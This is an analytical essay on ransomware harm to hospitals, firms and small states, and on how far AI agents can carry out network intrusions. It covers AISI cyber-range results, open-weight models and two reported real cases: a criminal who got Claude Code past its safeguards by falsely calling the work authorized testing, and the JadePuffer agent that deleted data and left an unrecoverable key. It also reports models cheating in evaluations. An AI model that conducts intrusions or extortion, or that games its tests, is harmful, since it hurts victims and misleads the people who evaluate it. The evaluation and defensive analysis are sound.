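In-hospital deaths among patients already admitted when a ransomware attack began rose by 34 to 38%, according to the published abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives an increase of 1.27 percentage points using the first set of comparison hospitals, where the average death rate was 3.74%, and 1.40 points using the second, where it was 3.64%. That is about 13 or 14 additional deaths per 1,000 such patients. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital "is still a really unlikely event."

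| Comparison hospitals | Final estimate | Without the two largest attacks | Earlier draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | +1.27 (0.44) | +1.15 (0.60) | +0.77 |
| Hospitals attacked later | +1.40 (0.45) | +1.26 (0.57) | +1.2 |

(Increase in in-hospital deaths, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets where the appendix gives them.)

The standard errors are large, and with the first comparison group the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks hardly changes the estimate but makes it less precise, and with the first group it is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The draft's estimate for that group was much smaller and also not significant at that level. The draft also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients may have been close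 to death anyway, or the broader measure may be noisier.

The 34% figure also needs care, because it compares the extra deaths with the average risk of everyone in the sample. Even at hospitals that were not attacked, patients still in hospital on the day in question had a death rate nearly three percentage points higher than other patients. A rough calculation from the appendix suggests that, relative to their own expected risk, the increase is closer to a fifth than a third. This does not change the figure of 13 deaths per 1,000.

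The finding is still hard to dismiss. Every estimate in the table is positive, and in the draft the effect was larger where the news had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the harm. A bigger limitation for small organizations is that few of the hospitals were small. Critical access hospitals, which are small and rural, made up 7% of the attacked hospitals and 20% of the matched ones. Nobody has shown that patients at such hospitals die at the same rate during an attack. Rural hospitals do lose about as much of their work as urban ones. Admissions fell in the first week by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones, according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?*.

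Hospitals also lose income. Across all the attacked hospitals, the number of patients fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital would lose about $1.5 million, or 0.66 percent of annual revenue, before paying for an investigation or lawyers. Most hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits, so that could be a large part of a year's profit.

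### Did one password destroy KNP?

KNP Logistics, a British haulage group, became the standard example of a firm put out of business by ransomware. Its oldest company, Knights of Old, was founded in 1865. The group was not small, with about 500 lorries and 900 employees, but it had very little money to spare. In the year to May 2022 it made a pre-tax profit of £1 million on a turnover of £94.5 million, according to Motor Transport's *Cyber attack pushes KNP Logistics into administration with loss of 730 jobs* (2023).

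In June 2023 a gang called Akira got into the company's systems, probably by guessing an employee's password. According to Motor Transport, the gang encrypted the data and destroyed the servers, backups and disaster recovery systems. The company had cyber insurance and said its IT met industry standards. Paul Abbott, then a director, recalls in the BBC's *IT warning after hackers close 160-year-old firm* that the board felt it was "in a very good place" on security.

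Akira did not state a price in its note. A negotiation firm suggested that it might be as much as £5 million, according to the BBC. Motor Transport reported that the negotiators said payments to Akira typically started at $5 million (£3.7 million) but averaged $2 million (£1.5 million) in the 20 cases they had settled. Even the average was more than KNP had earned in a year. The company went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in September. About 730 people lost their jobs, and the sale of one subsidiary saved about 170 other jobs, according to The Record's *UK logistics firm blames ransomware attack for insolvency, 730 redundancies*.

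People close to the company disagree about how much of the collapse to blame on the attack. Abbott told Carfrae (2024), in *Cybercrime Part Three*, how ransomware had brought down the business in three months. The Record reports that the group was already struggling, and quotes the joint administrator on both "challenging market conditions" and KNP's failure to secure urgent investment because of the attack. *One cyber incident away from insolvency* (2023), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the attack the catalyst. A driver who said he was owed five weeks' wages told the BBC, "We think there's more to it than just the cyber attack" (*Kettering firm KNP Logistics Group's sudden collapse upsets drivers*).

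Most of these accounts can be true together. Akira got in by guessing a password, but KNP had little room to recover because its profit margin was about 1% in a poor market, which left it dependent on its lender's patience. Abbott says that KNP kept winning new business after the attack but could not restore its financial records in time to satisfy that lender. A richer firm might have survived the same attack, and KNP might have survived the poor market if it had not been attacked.

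KNP may also have missed a chance to recover its files. In July 2023 the security company Avast published a free tool for unlocking files that Akira had encrypted. Specialists had already been sharing it privately. The Record could not establish whether KNP could have used it. The tool would not have rebuilt the destroyed servers, but a victim with good advisers would at least learn that such tools exist.

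### Do 60% of small firms close within six months?

The National Cyber Security Alliance, an American nonprofit, says it cannot verify the original source of a statistic often cited alongside KNP's story, that 60% of small businesses that suffer a cyberattack close within six months. Writers usually credit the figure to the Alliance, which says it is a third-party statistic from 2011 that did not come from its own research. The Alliance had repeated the figure in an infographic on its website but has since removed the infographic.

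Politicians and officials were already quoting the 60% cyberattack statistic when reporters at Nextgov, a news site about government technology, searched exhaustively for a study behind it and found none (Sjouwerman, 2017, *How A Fake Cybersecurity Statistic Raced Through Washington*). Companies that sell security services to small firms still had it on their homepages in 2026, according to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026).

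The 60% figure is also implausible. The BBC reports that a British government survey estimated that businesses there suffered about 19,000 ransomware attacks in a single year. If 60% of the victims had closed, ransomware would have shut down more than 11,000 British businesses that year. Dissent (2025), in *IT warning after 160-year-old firm goes into administration following a ransomware attack*, writes on the site DataBreaches that closures caused solely by an attack are often hard to find. Lewis Silkin also calls such failures relatively rare.

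No one knows what share of firms fail after a ransomware attack. Companies in Britain don't have to report attacks or ransom payments, and a small shop can close without anyone asking why. Some firms certainly fail, and those with thin margins and impatient lenders are presumably the most likely to. But most victims seem to survive, often with a large bill.

### Victims that nobody broke into

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that handles insurance claims and payments for a large part of American medicine. The attack disrupted care across the country, exposed the health information of 100 million people and cost $2.4 billion to respond to (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025, *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*). A clinic that relied on Change could not have prevented the disruption by patching its own machines and testing its own backups.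 Nather's point about influence applies here, and a small practice may not be able to switch to a competitor quickly.

A good shared supplier may protect small organizations better than they could protect themselves, but thousands of them then depend on a single set of defenses, so a criminal no longer has to find or study them one by one.

Harm from an attack on a hospital also spreads to others nearby. When a hospital stops taking ambulances, patients go elsewhere, and McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals absorbed nearly all of the emergency visits that the attacked hospital lost. There was no detectable rise in deaths among the nearby hospitals' own patients. About 4% of American hospitals were attacked between 2016 and 2021, but the attacks affected about a quarter of the country's hospital markets.

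## What happens when the victim is a small state?

Patients turned away from one hospital can usually go to another, but a country has only one customs service and one tax office. A national government also has no higher level of government to ask for help. St. Paul could turn to the governor and the FBI, but a small state has to ask foreign governments, which can refuse or delay.

In other respects a small state can resemble the clinic. Its ministries may share one network, and the few officials who understand it may all leave after an election. But unlike a town or firm, a state can declare a national emergency, borrow on its own credit and sign treaties. It also can't go out of business as KNP did.

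### Costa Rica loses its tax and customs systems

In April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang that researchers believe operated from Russia, broke into the finance ministry of Costa Rica, a country of about five million people. Lostri and Wood (2023), in *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response*, cite a security company that dates the break-in to April 11. The technology ministry found out only on April 17, after the finance ministry had been dealing with the attack for days. Jorge Mora Flores, then the country's director of digital governance, told Lostri and Wood that the rules on reporting incidents were too weak. Agencies communicated badly, so those outside the finance ministry had little time to prepare.

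Conti encrypted the finance ministry's data and put the digital tax service and the customs system out of action. The attacks eventually hit 27 public bodies, nine of them severely. On April 21 the government ordered all central agencies to report every incident, including those they thought they had under control.

Accounts of the ransom demand conflict. Krebs on Security reported that Conti asked for $10 million and doubled the figure when Costa Rica refused. According to QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers*, the gang started at $20 million and came down to $10 million. Krebs's version is probably more reliable because it was written during the crisis. The government paid nothing. The gang stole about 672 gigabytes and published almost 97% of it, according to INCIBE's *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute. The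 published data amounted to about 15 times as much as Interlock posted from St. Paul.

Rodrigo Chaves became president on May 8 and declared a national emergency the same day. Costa Rican law reserves such emergencies for war, internal unrest and public calamity, and the constitutional court interprets those terms strictly. In the decree, published in the official gazette La Gaceta (2022), Chaves and two ministers therefore argued that cyberattacks may be foreseeable in general, but that nobody could have known the scale or methods of this one, which made it an unavoidable disaster. This argument was rather lenient on the government, whose agencies had failed to warn one another. The declaration gave Chaves access to emergency funds outside the ordinary budget rules and allowed municipalities and state companies to contribute.

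### The second attack

By the time Chaves took office, officials thought the worst was over. Mora Flores believes the change of government broke up the response teams and gave the criminals an opening. On May 31 a gang called Hive, which shared several members with Conti, used stolen passwords to attack the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals. The fund had to take the national electronic health records offline.

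Lostri and Wood cite local reports that the attack affected 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. Leandro Ulloa, a doctor who works for the fund, puts the count at 847 of 996 in *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social* (2023). She also counts 9,600 infected computers and tablets out of 39,650, which is 24%, although she gives the share as 27%.

Her own hospital, which has 77 beds and serves about 50,000 people, lost nine of its ten servers. Printers produced pages of meaningless symbols, and staff switched off every computer. Doctors went back to paper charts, the laboratory processed tests by hand, and the pharmacy filled prescriptions a day late. Managers messaged each other on WhatsApp because they had no email. The hospital got its records, laboratory and pharmacy systems back within the next three months.

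Spain had donated 100,000 licenses for a tool that blocks ransomware, presumably microClaudia, a Spanish program that the fund began installing after the April attacks. Leandro Ulloa found that every infected machine either lacked microClaudia or had an outdated version. This doesn't prove that the tool would have stopped Hive, because she doesn't say how many up-to-date machines the ransomware reached. But it suggests that the aid fell short on installation and updates rather than licenses, since Spain had given Costa Rica more than twice as many licenses as the fund had devices.

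The government had spent more than $24 million on its response by June 2022, about $18 million of it from the fund's own budget. Estimates of the damage to trade range from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database kept by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, attributes the higher figure to the country's chamber of foreign trade, which represents companies that were losing money. The attack barely affected the national finances. *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks*, a credit analysis, still projected a deficit close to the earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP.

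QCostarica reports that the technology minister confirmed that patient records had been permanently lost, particularly in cancer care. Eight months after the attack, the government's systems were still not fully working.

Costa Rica would have done worse without outside help. Spain sent a technical team and the licenses, Israel supplied intelligence, and Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools. The United States gave technical support and offered up to $10 million for information leading to Conti's leaders. In March 2023 it announced plans for $25 million more in aid, about as much as the whole response had cost. Mora Flores stressed that these relationships existed before the attack. Costa Rica had already signed cooperation agreements with Spain and Israel, so its officials knew whom to contact for help.

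### Vanuatu and Albania

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 320,000 people spread over dozens of islands, lost its government network on November 6, 2022, the day after a new government took office. Ministries shared the network, so email, internet phones, the police website and the emergency lines failed together. By some accounts, the trouble had started a week earlier and officials had blamed the weather.

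Vanuatu's civil servants switched to pen and paper after the attack, and many opened Gmail accounts. Hospitals postponed operations and then canceled them, according to Islands Business' *Vanuatu ransomware attack a lesson for others*. The government also lost court records. Australia sent a team to help, and by November 30, the prime minister said, 70% of the servers were working again. Connecticut Public's *The Pacific island nation of Vanuatu has been knocked offline* (2022) put the outage at more than a month, and Islands Business reported that rebuilding and strengthening the servers took several months. The government never confirmed that the attack was ransomware.

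Vanuatu's recovery was not especially slow. St. Paul took longer to restore a similar share of its systems, though Vanuatu surely had fewer to restore. Small size can also make improvising easier. An official in the climate ministry said that after a few chaotic days everyone was working by telephone and private email, and that "we are resilient in Vanuatu as a small country."

Iranian state hackers, who did not need to make money, attacked the government of Albania, a country of fewer than three million people. They had been inside the government's network for about 14 months, copying email from time to time, according to *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. On July 15, 2022, they encrypted files and wiped disks. Microsoft sent its response team and attributed the attack to Iran with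 high confidence.

Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, the first country known to do so over a cyberattack, MeriTalk reported. Iranian hackers attacked again in September, and American agencies thought the second attack was probably retaliation for the public accusation and the diplomatic break. Albania could at least count on its allies. It belongs to NATO, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran.

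People carried out all of these attacks, and there is still little published evidence on AI-driven attacks against small states. Spying on Albania's government for 14 months took staff, which a hostile state will usually reserve for countries it cares about. If agents did the reading and waiting, a government as small as Vanuatu's might also become worth spying on.

### Can a small state pursue its attackers?

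A state must identify attackers before it can pursue them abroad. Albania relied on Microsoft and American investigators for much of this work, and a government that depends on others for evidence may not control when it becomes public. It may also prefer to stay silent. The Strategist's *The Pacific needs greater cyber resilience as malicious actors break into networks* presents an official warning about APT40, a hacking group linked to China's intelligence service, as a sign of smaller nations' caution about publicly blaming other states.

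To get evidence held abroad, a state usually has to request mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities ask another's to obtain records or question witnesses. Extradition requires another request, and the other country must be willing to hand over the suspect. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so identifying a member of Conti would not have been enough to bring him before a Costa Rican court.

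The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, commits its members to outlaw the same basic computer crimes, preserve electronic evidence for one another and run a 24-hour contact point. Costa Rica had joined before 2022, but Russia never has. The UN General Assembly adopted a wider cybercrime convention in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to take effect. Even then, a country may refuse to extradite its own nationals if its law forbids it. It should then pass the case to its own prosecutors when asked, but a government that is sheltering a gang is unlikely to prosecute it vigorously.

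Treaties also create work for a small justice ministry, which has to answer other countries' requests as well as write its own. In practice, small states depend heavily on police forces in larger ones. German, Dutch and American authorities, working with Europol, shut down Hive in January 2023. The shutdown helped Costa Rica, which could not have done it alone, but it came almost eight months after the attack on the country's hospitals.

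### Who gets warnings and restricted models?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to a group of mostly American organizations so they could fix their systems first. Other governments then had to bargain for access. Anthropic refused European Union regulators, while three Japanese banks reportedly got the model after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*.

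Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reported that OpenAI then offered the EU its own latest model, which had scored slightly higher than Mythos on one set of British government tests (71.4% to 68.6%). The EU is a huge market with the power to regulate both companies, while Vanuatu has very little to offer either of them.

Britain did better because it had experts ready. Its AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos within six days of the announcement (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). The institute can pay specialists twice the normal civil service salary. A few such salaries could use up a small state's whole cybersecurity budget.

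Exclusion from restricted models may matter less than it seems. If Microsoft uses one to repair Windows, Vanuatu receives the same update as everyone else. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, points out that most successful attacks use known, unpatched flaws, and recommends open models that a country can run itself without fearing that Washington will cut off access. This is a fair argument about moderately capable agents, but suppliers won't examine a tax system that a ministry built for itself, and an open model still needs someone who can check its findings and make the repairs.

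Foreign aid often fails to pay for that person. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that donors to the Pacific islands tend to give lump sums for one-time capital spending. Pacific governments have also complained that donors coordinate badly, according to The Strategist's *Pacific Cyber Week 2025 shows the way forward*. An INTERPOL report, summarized in Transparency International New Zealand's *Pacific Island states in the crosshairs*, found that criminals increasingly target the countries least able to respond and often use those countries' systems to reach other targets.

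Several governments could share a regional response team, employing specialists that none could afford alone. But like the National Guard team in St. Paul, it could not help many victims at once.

### What did Estonia have?

Estonia is the usual example of a small country that can defend itself against cyberattacks. It has about 1.3 million people, far fewer than Costa Rica and about four times as many as Vanuatu. In 2007, after its government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers disrupted the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers on and off for about three weeks, mostly by flooding them with traffic. That is easier to recover from than having servers encrypted. Estonia asked Russia for legal assistance in finding those responsible, and Russia refused.

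Estonia's defenses rely partly on good design. Its agencies keep separate databases and exchange data through a secure system called X-Road, so a break-in at one agency need not expose the others. Residents log in to public services with cryptographic identity cards, which are much harder to steal than passwords. The government also keeps copies of vital data on servers in Luxembourg. Other small states could adopt similar measures, but they would have to replace systems already in use, while Estonia built many of its systems from scratch after independence in 1991.

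Estonia's people and allies are harder to copy. Its banks and software companies employ many specialists, some of whom volunteer in a cyber unit of the national defense league, so the state can call on skills it doesn't pay for full time. Vanuatu has few such employers, and anyone it trains can probably earn more in Australia. Estonia has also belonged to NATO and the EU since 2004, and its border with Russia has kept its politicians interested in security. Mora Flores named limited political will, along with tight budgets, as a main obstacle in developing countries.

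Estonia still depends on foreign suppliers. In 2017 researchers told its government that a flaw in a foreign-made chip had weakened the security of hundreds of thousands of its identity cards. Estonian engineers developed a fix that people could install from home, and the state later sued the company that made the cards and settled. A government without such engineers and lawyers might have had to wait for the manufacturer to solve the problem.

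## How capable must an agent be to break into a weakly defended network?

Researchers test how much of an attack like the one on Costa Rica an AI agent could carry out alone by running agents in *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for training and testing. Several of the best-known ranges belong to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tested Mythos within days of its announcement.

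AISI also uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and no model could solve any of them before April 2025. But each exercise tests one skill, and a real break-in may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones," a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. The designers laid out a route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

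*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Models were still making progress when they reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably raise their scores.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower," a range focused on the computers that run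 industrial equipment, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models reliably, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, some models sometimes completed the whole attack without help, and a criminal with thousands of targets doesn't need to succeed every time.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because its test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

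A defending agent can stop an attacking agent or slow it down. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending one. On two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none against the most effective defensive arrangement. In a military scenario, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none. In a business scenario, the attacker still got in, but it advanced about a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines. The runs on the two test networks lasted only an hour, and an attacker with more time might have done better. Most of the researchers work for a company that develops security agents or one that supplies cyber ranges, so independent groups should repeat the experiment.

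Agents also have weaknesses that a watchful defender could exploit. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, leading models completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but they missed hidden ways in, and their results varied greatly from run to run. They struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in and left warning signs when they faced defenses.

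Evaluators also have to check how a model reached its goal, because a result obtained by exploiting the test itself is poor evidence of how the model would perform against a real network. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Agents against a hardened network

By December 2026, the best models could also beat a much better defended simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security controls and no planted attack route. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research systems and automated protection on its machines. AISI built it with the help of an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

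GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a success brought in $20,000, as in the invented example of 10,000 small firms, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would break even if about 0.8% of the targets were viable. The $168 covers only computing, and the attacker would still have to get into each network and collect the money.

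AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and a setup error gave the models more access than the designers intended. One of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and no security team responded to the attack. The network had no cloud accounts, real users or old, forgotten systems. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

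Agents still have serious difficulty breaking into real software without planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real systems, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level.

An agent no longer has to be among the best available to break into a weakly defended network. Models from spring 2026 could already do so some of the time, and by the end of that year they were well behind the leading models.

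### Is an undefended range like a clinic?

The absence of defenders matters much more in a test of a bank's security than in a test of the clinic's, because nobody watches the clinic's network at night. A clumsy agent that a bank would expel within an hour might set off a dozen alerts at the clinic that the technician wouldn't see until Tuesday. Both Astra models' median runs on the hardened range were short enough to fit between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

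The clinic's network may even be easier to break into than the range. "The Last Ones" has four sections that the agent must cross, whereas the clinic's network is undivided. An agent that gets only halfway through the range's 32 steps, as Opus 4.6 did on average, might still be able to reach everything of value at the clinic. This is an untested guess based on the layout of the two networks.

But the range starts with the attacker already inside the network. Among large British organizations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in software exposed to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or attacks on remote services, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The clinic is exposed to all four, and its unpatched remote-access program is an obvious way in. An agent can try these routes too, but a score on "The Last Ones" doesn't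 measure how often it would succeed.

Some attackers also benefit from the work of earlier ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on another model's progress against a target. RAND's researchers infer that a system could be quicker and cheaper to attack if it is only partly patched or its owner never fully dealt with an earlier incident. A clinic that recovers its files without finding out how the intruders got in would be in that position.

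The range's designers also made sure there was a way through it. Many neglected networks probably have one by accident, but others have very little to attack. A shop with two laptops and a cloud email account has no internal database, and a large technology company handles most of its security. Small organizations may also have more protection than the range. Laptops come with antivirus software, and many small firms use an outside security provider, although that provider may not watch for intruders at night.

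Real networks are also messier, with forgotten old machines and staff who switch things off without warning. The mess adds weaknesses, but it could confuse an agent that already struggles with long sequences of steps, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

A range without defenders is a reasonable model of a small office that runs its own servers and has already let an intruder in, but a poor model of a firm that keeps nearly everything with a good cloud provider. Parts of some large organizations' networks also resemble such a range, as the old part of Equifax's did.

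### How soon can anyone download such a model?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on their own computers and can control who uses these closed models. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

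The lag varies from 4 to 7 months partly because the tests differ. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, scoring below a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders in cyber ability. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

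A third Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, soon went further. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the weights were later released.

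| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps out of 32 | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3's average was close to the one Opus 4.6 had reached five months earlier. By the time Kimi K3 reached that level, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, so it was still far behind them. Its single complete run would put it only about three months behind Mythos Preview, but one success in ten could be luck, so the average is a better guide. In a broader assessment, CAISI found a similar lag for GLM-5.2, whose overall abilities were comparable to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

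The lag could grow again. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

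### Why safeguards do not bind downloaded models

Sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. One reason may be that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that the evaluators' version lacked. Criminals may also have needed time to learn to use it. And a catastrophe is the wrong thing to look for if the likely victims are clinics and towns, whose troubles seldom make national news.

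None of these controls work once someone runs a copy of the model on their own computer, because the developer can't see what the copy is doing or take it back. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. Zhuo and colleagues point out that further training on a small set of examples can be enough, and that the developer has no effective way to update the safeguards in copies already in circulation. They add that closed models can leak too. The safeguards of the Chinese models barely hindered the official tests, and Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks.

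### What the lag means for a town

AISI describes the lag of 4 to 7 months as time for defenders to prepare. A bank can do a lot in that time, especially if it gets early access to a restricted model, but a town may not even have held a budget meeting about preparing by then.

Suppose a town buys servers and network equipment on the day a closed model gains a new ability to attack them, and expects to keep them for five years. If open models catch up in 4 to 7 months, anyone can download a model with that ability for the last 53 to 56 of those 60 months. Even if the lag tripled to 21 months, the equipment would be exposed for 39 months. A longer lag would help the town only modestly, because the town keeps its equipment for so much longer than the lag.

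Old equipment can be safe if the manufacturer still provides updates and somebody installs them. A cloud provider will do much of this work for the services a town rents. But Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to support modern security controls. If a town's water pumps depend on such a system, the town may have to disconnect them from the internet or find the money to replace the controls early.

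## What have AI agents done to small organizations so far?

Criminals were using AI agents against real organizations months before any model completed AISI's simulated company network. In the cases investigators have described, a person and an agent usually shared the work. How they shared it matters because, according to Herley, small organizations were safe mainly when each attack took a person's time. If someone still has to supervise the agent for every victim, attacks have become easier but still cost far more than the computing alone.

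### Seventeen organizations in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

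The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that listed preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorized security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology. It then helped with the break-ins, collected passwords and decided which files to take. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, so the criminal seems to have chosen victims because they were easy to break into rather than rich. One victim was a defense contractor, but the same scan could also have found a clinic with an unpatched remote-access program.

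The extortion was much like what Carlini and colleagues had tested on the Enron emails. Claude Code read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote notes that quoted the victim's figures and made threats based on its industry's regulations. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's report includes a reconstructed "profit plan" for an organization with donors, with options to demand money from the organization, sell its data or threaten its biggest donors one by one. A church or charity that could restore every file from backups might still fear threats to its donors.

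Anthropic does not report whether any victims paid or how long the criminal spent on each one. It does say that the instruction file was only a guide and that the agent made both tactical and strategic decisions, which suggests that the criminal did much less work than a conventional affiliate would.

Claude's safeguards failed to stop the campaign. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and began building a filter to detect similar activity.

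### JadePuffer and the missing key

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation run from start to finish by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that Langflow had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year earlier.

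The agent's main target was a separate server that held a database and the settings for an organization's software. It encrypted 1,342 of those settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It also deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, the data had already been copied elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The agent made a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it or sent it to anyone, so paying would not have brought the settings back. The payment address may have been wrong too. It appears as an example in documentation for Bitcoin developers, and the model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address works and has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, so the operator might control it. Clark could not tell which explanation was right.

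These mistakes are bad for the criminal's business, because victims who hear that payment doesn't work have no reason to pay. They are worse for a victim without good backups. An incident response firm might read the attacker's code and warn its client that paying was pointless, but the clinic's manager, still looking for such a firm on a Saturday, would have only the ransom note to go by.

An AI agent carried out the JadePuffer attack after a person had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, as ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports. Some early coverage said the attack had no human oversight, but Clark corrected this in an interview within days, according to HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*.

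Sysdig has good evidence for the agent's role in the attack. It recorded more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why the agent was taking each step. People rarely write such comments for commands they will use only once. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also acted on ordinary English text that somebody had planted for it to read. The planted text, and a passing reference to a "jail" that captured a file, suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy for recording attackers, though Clark doesn't say so. If it was, Sysdig could observe that server closely but saw the database attack mostly through the code the agent sent.

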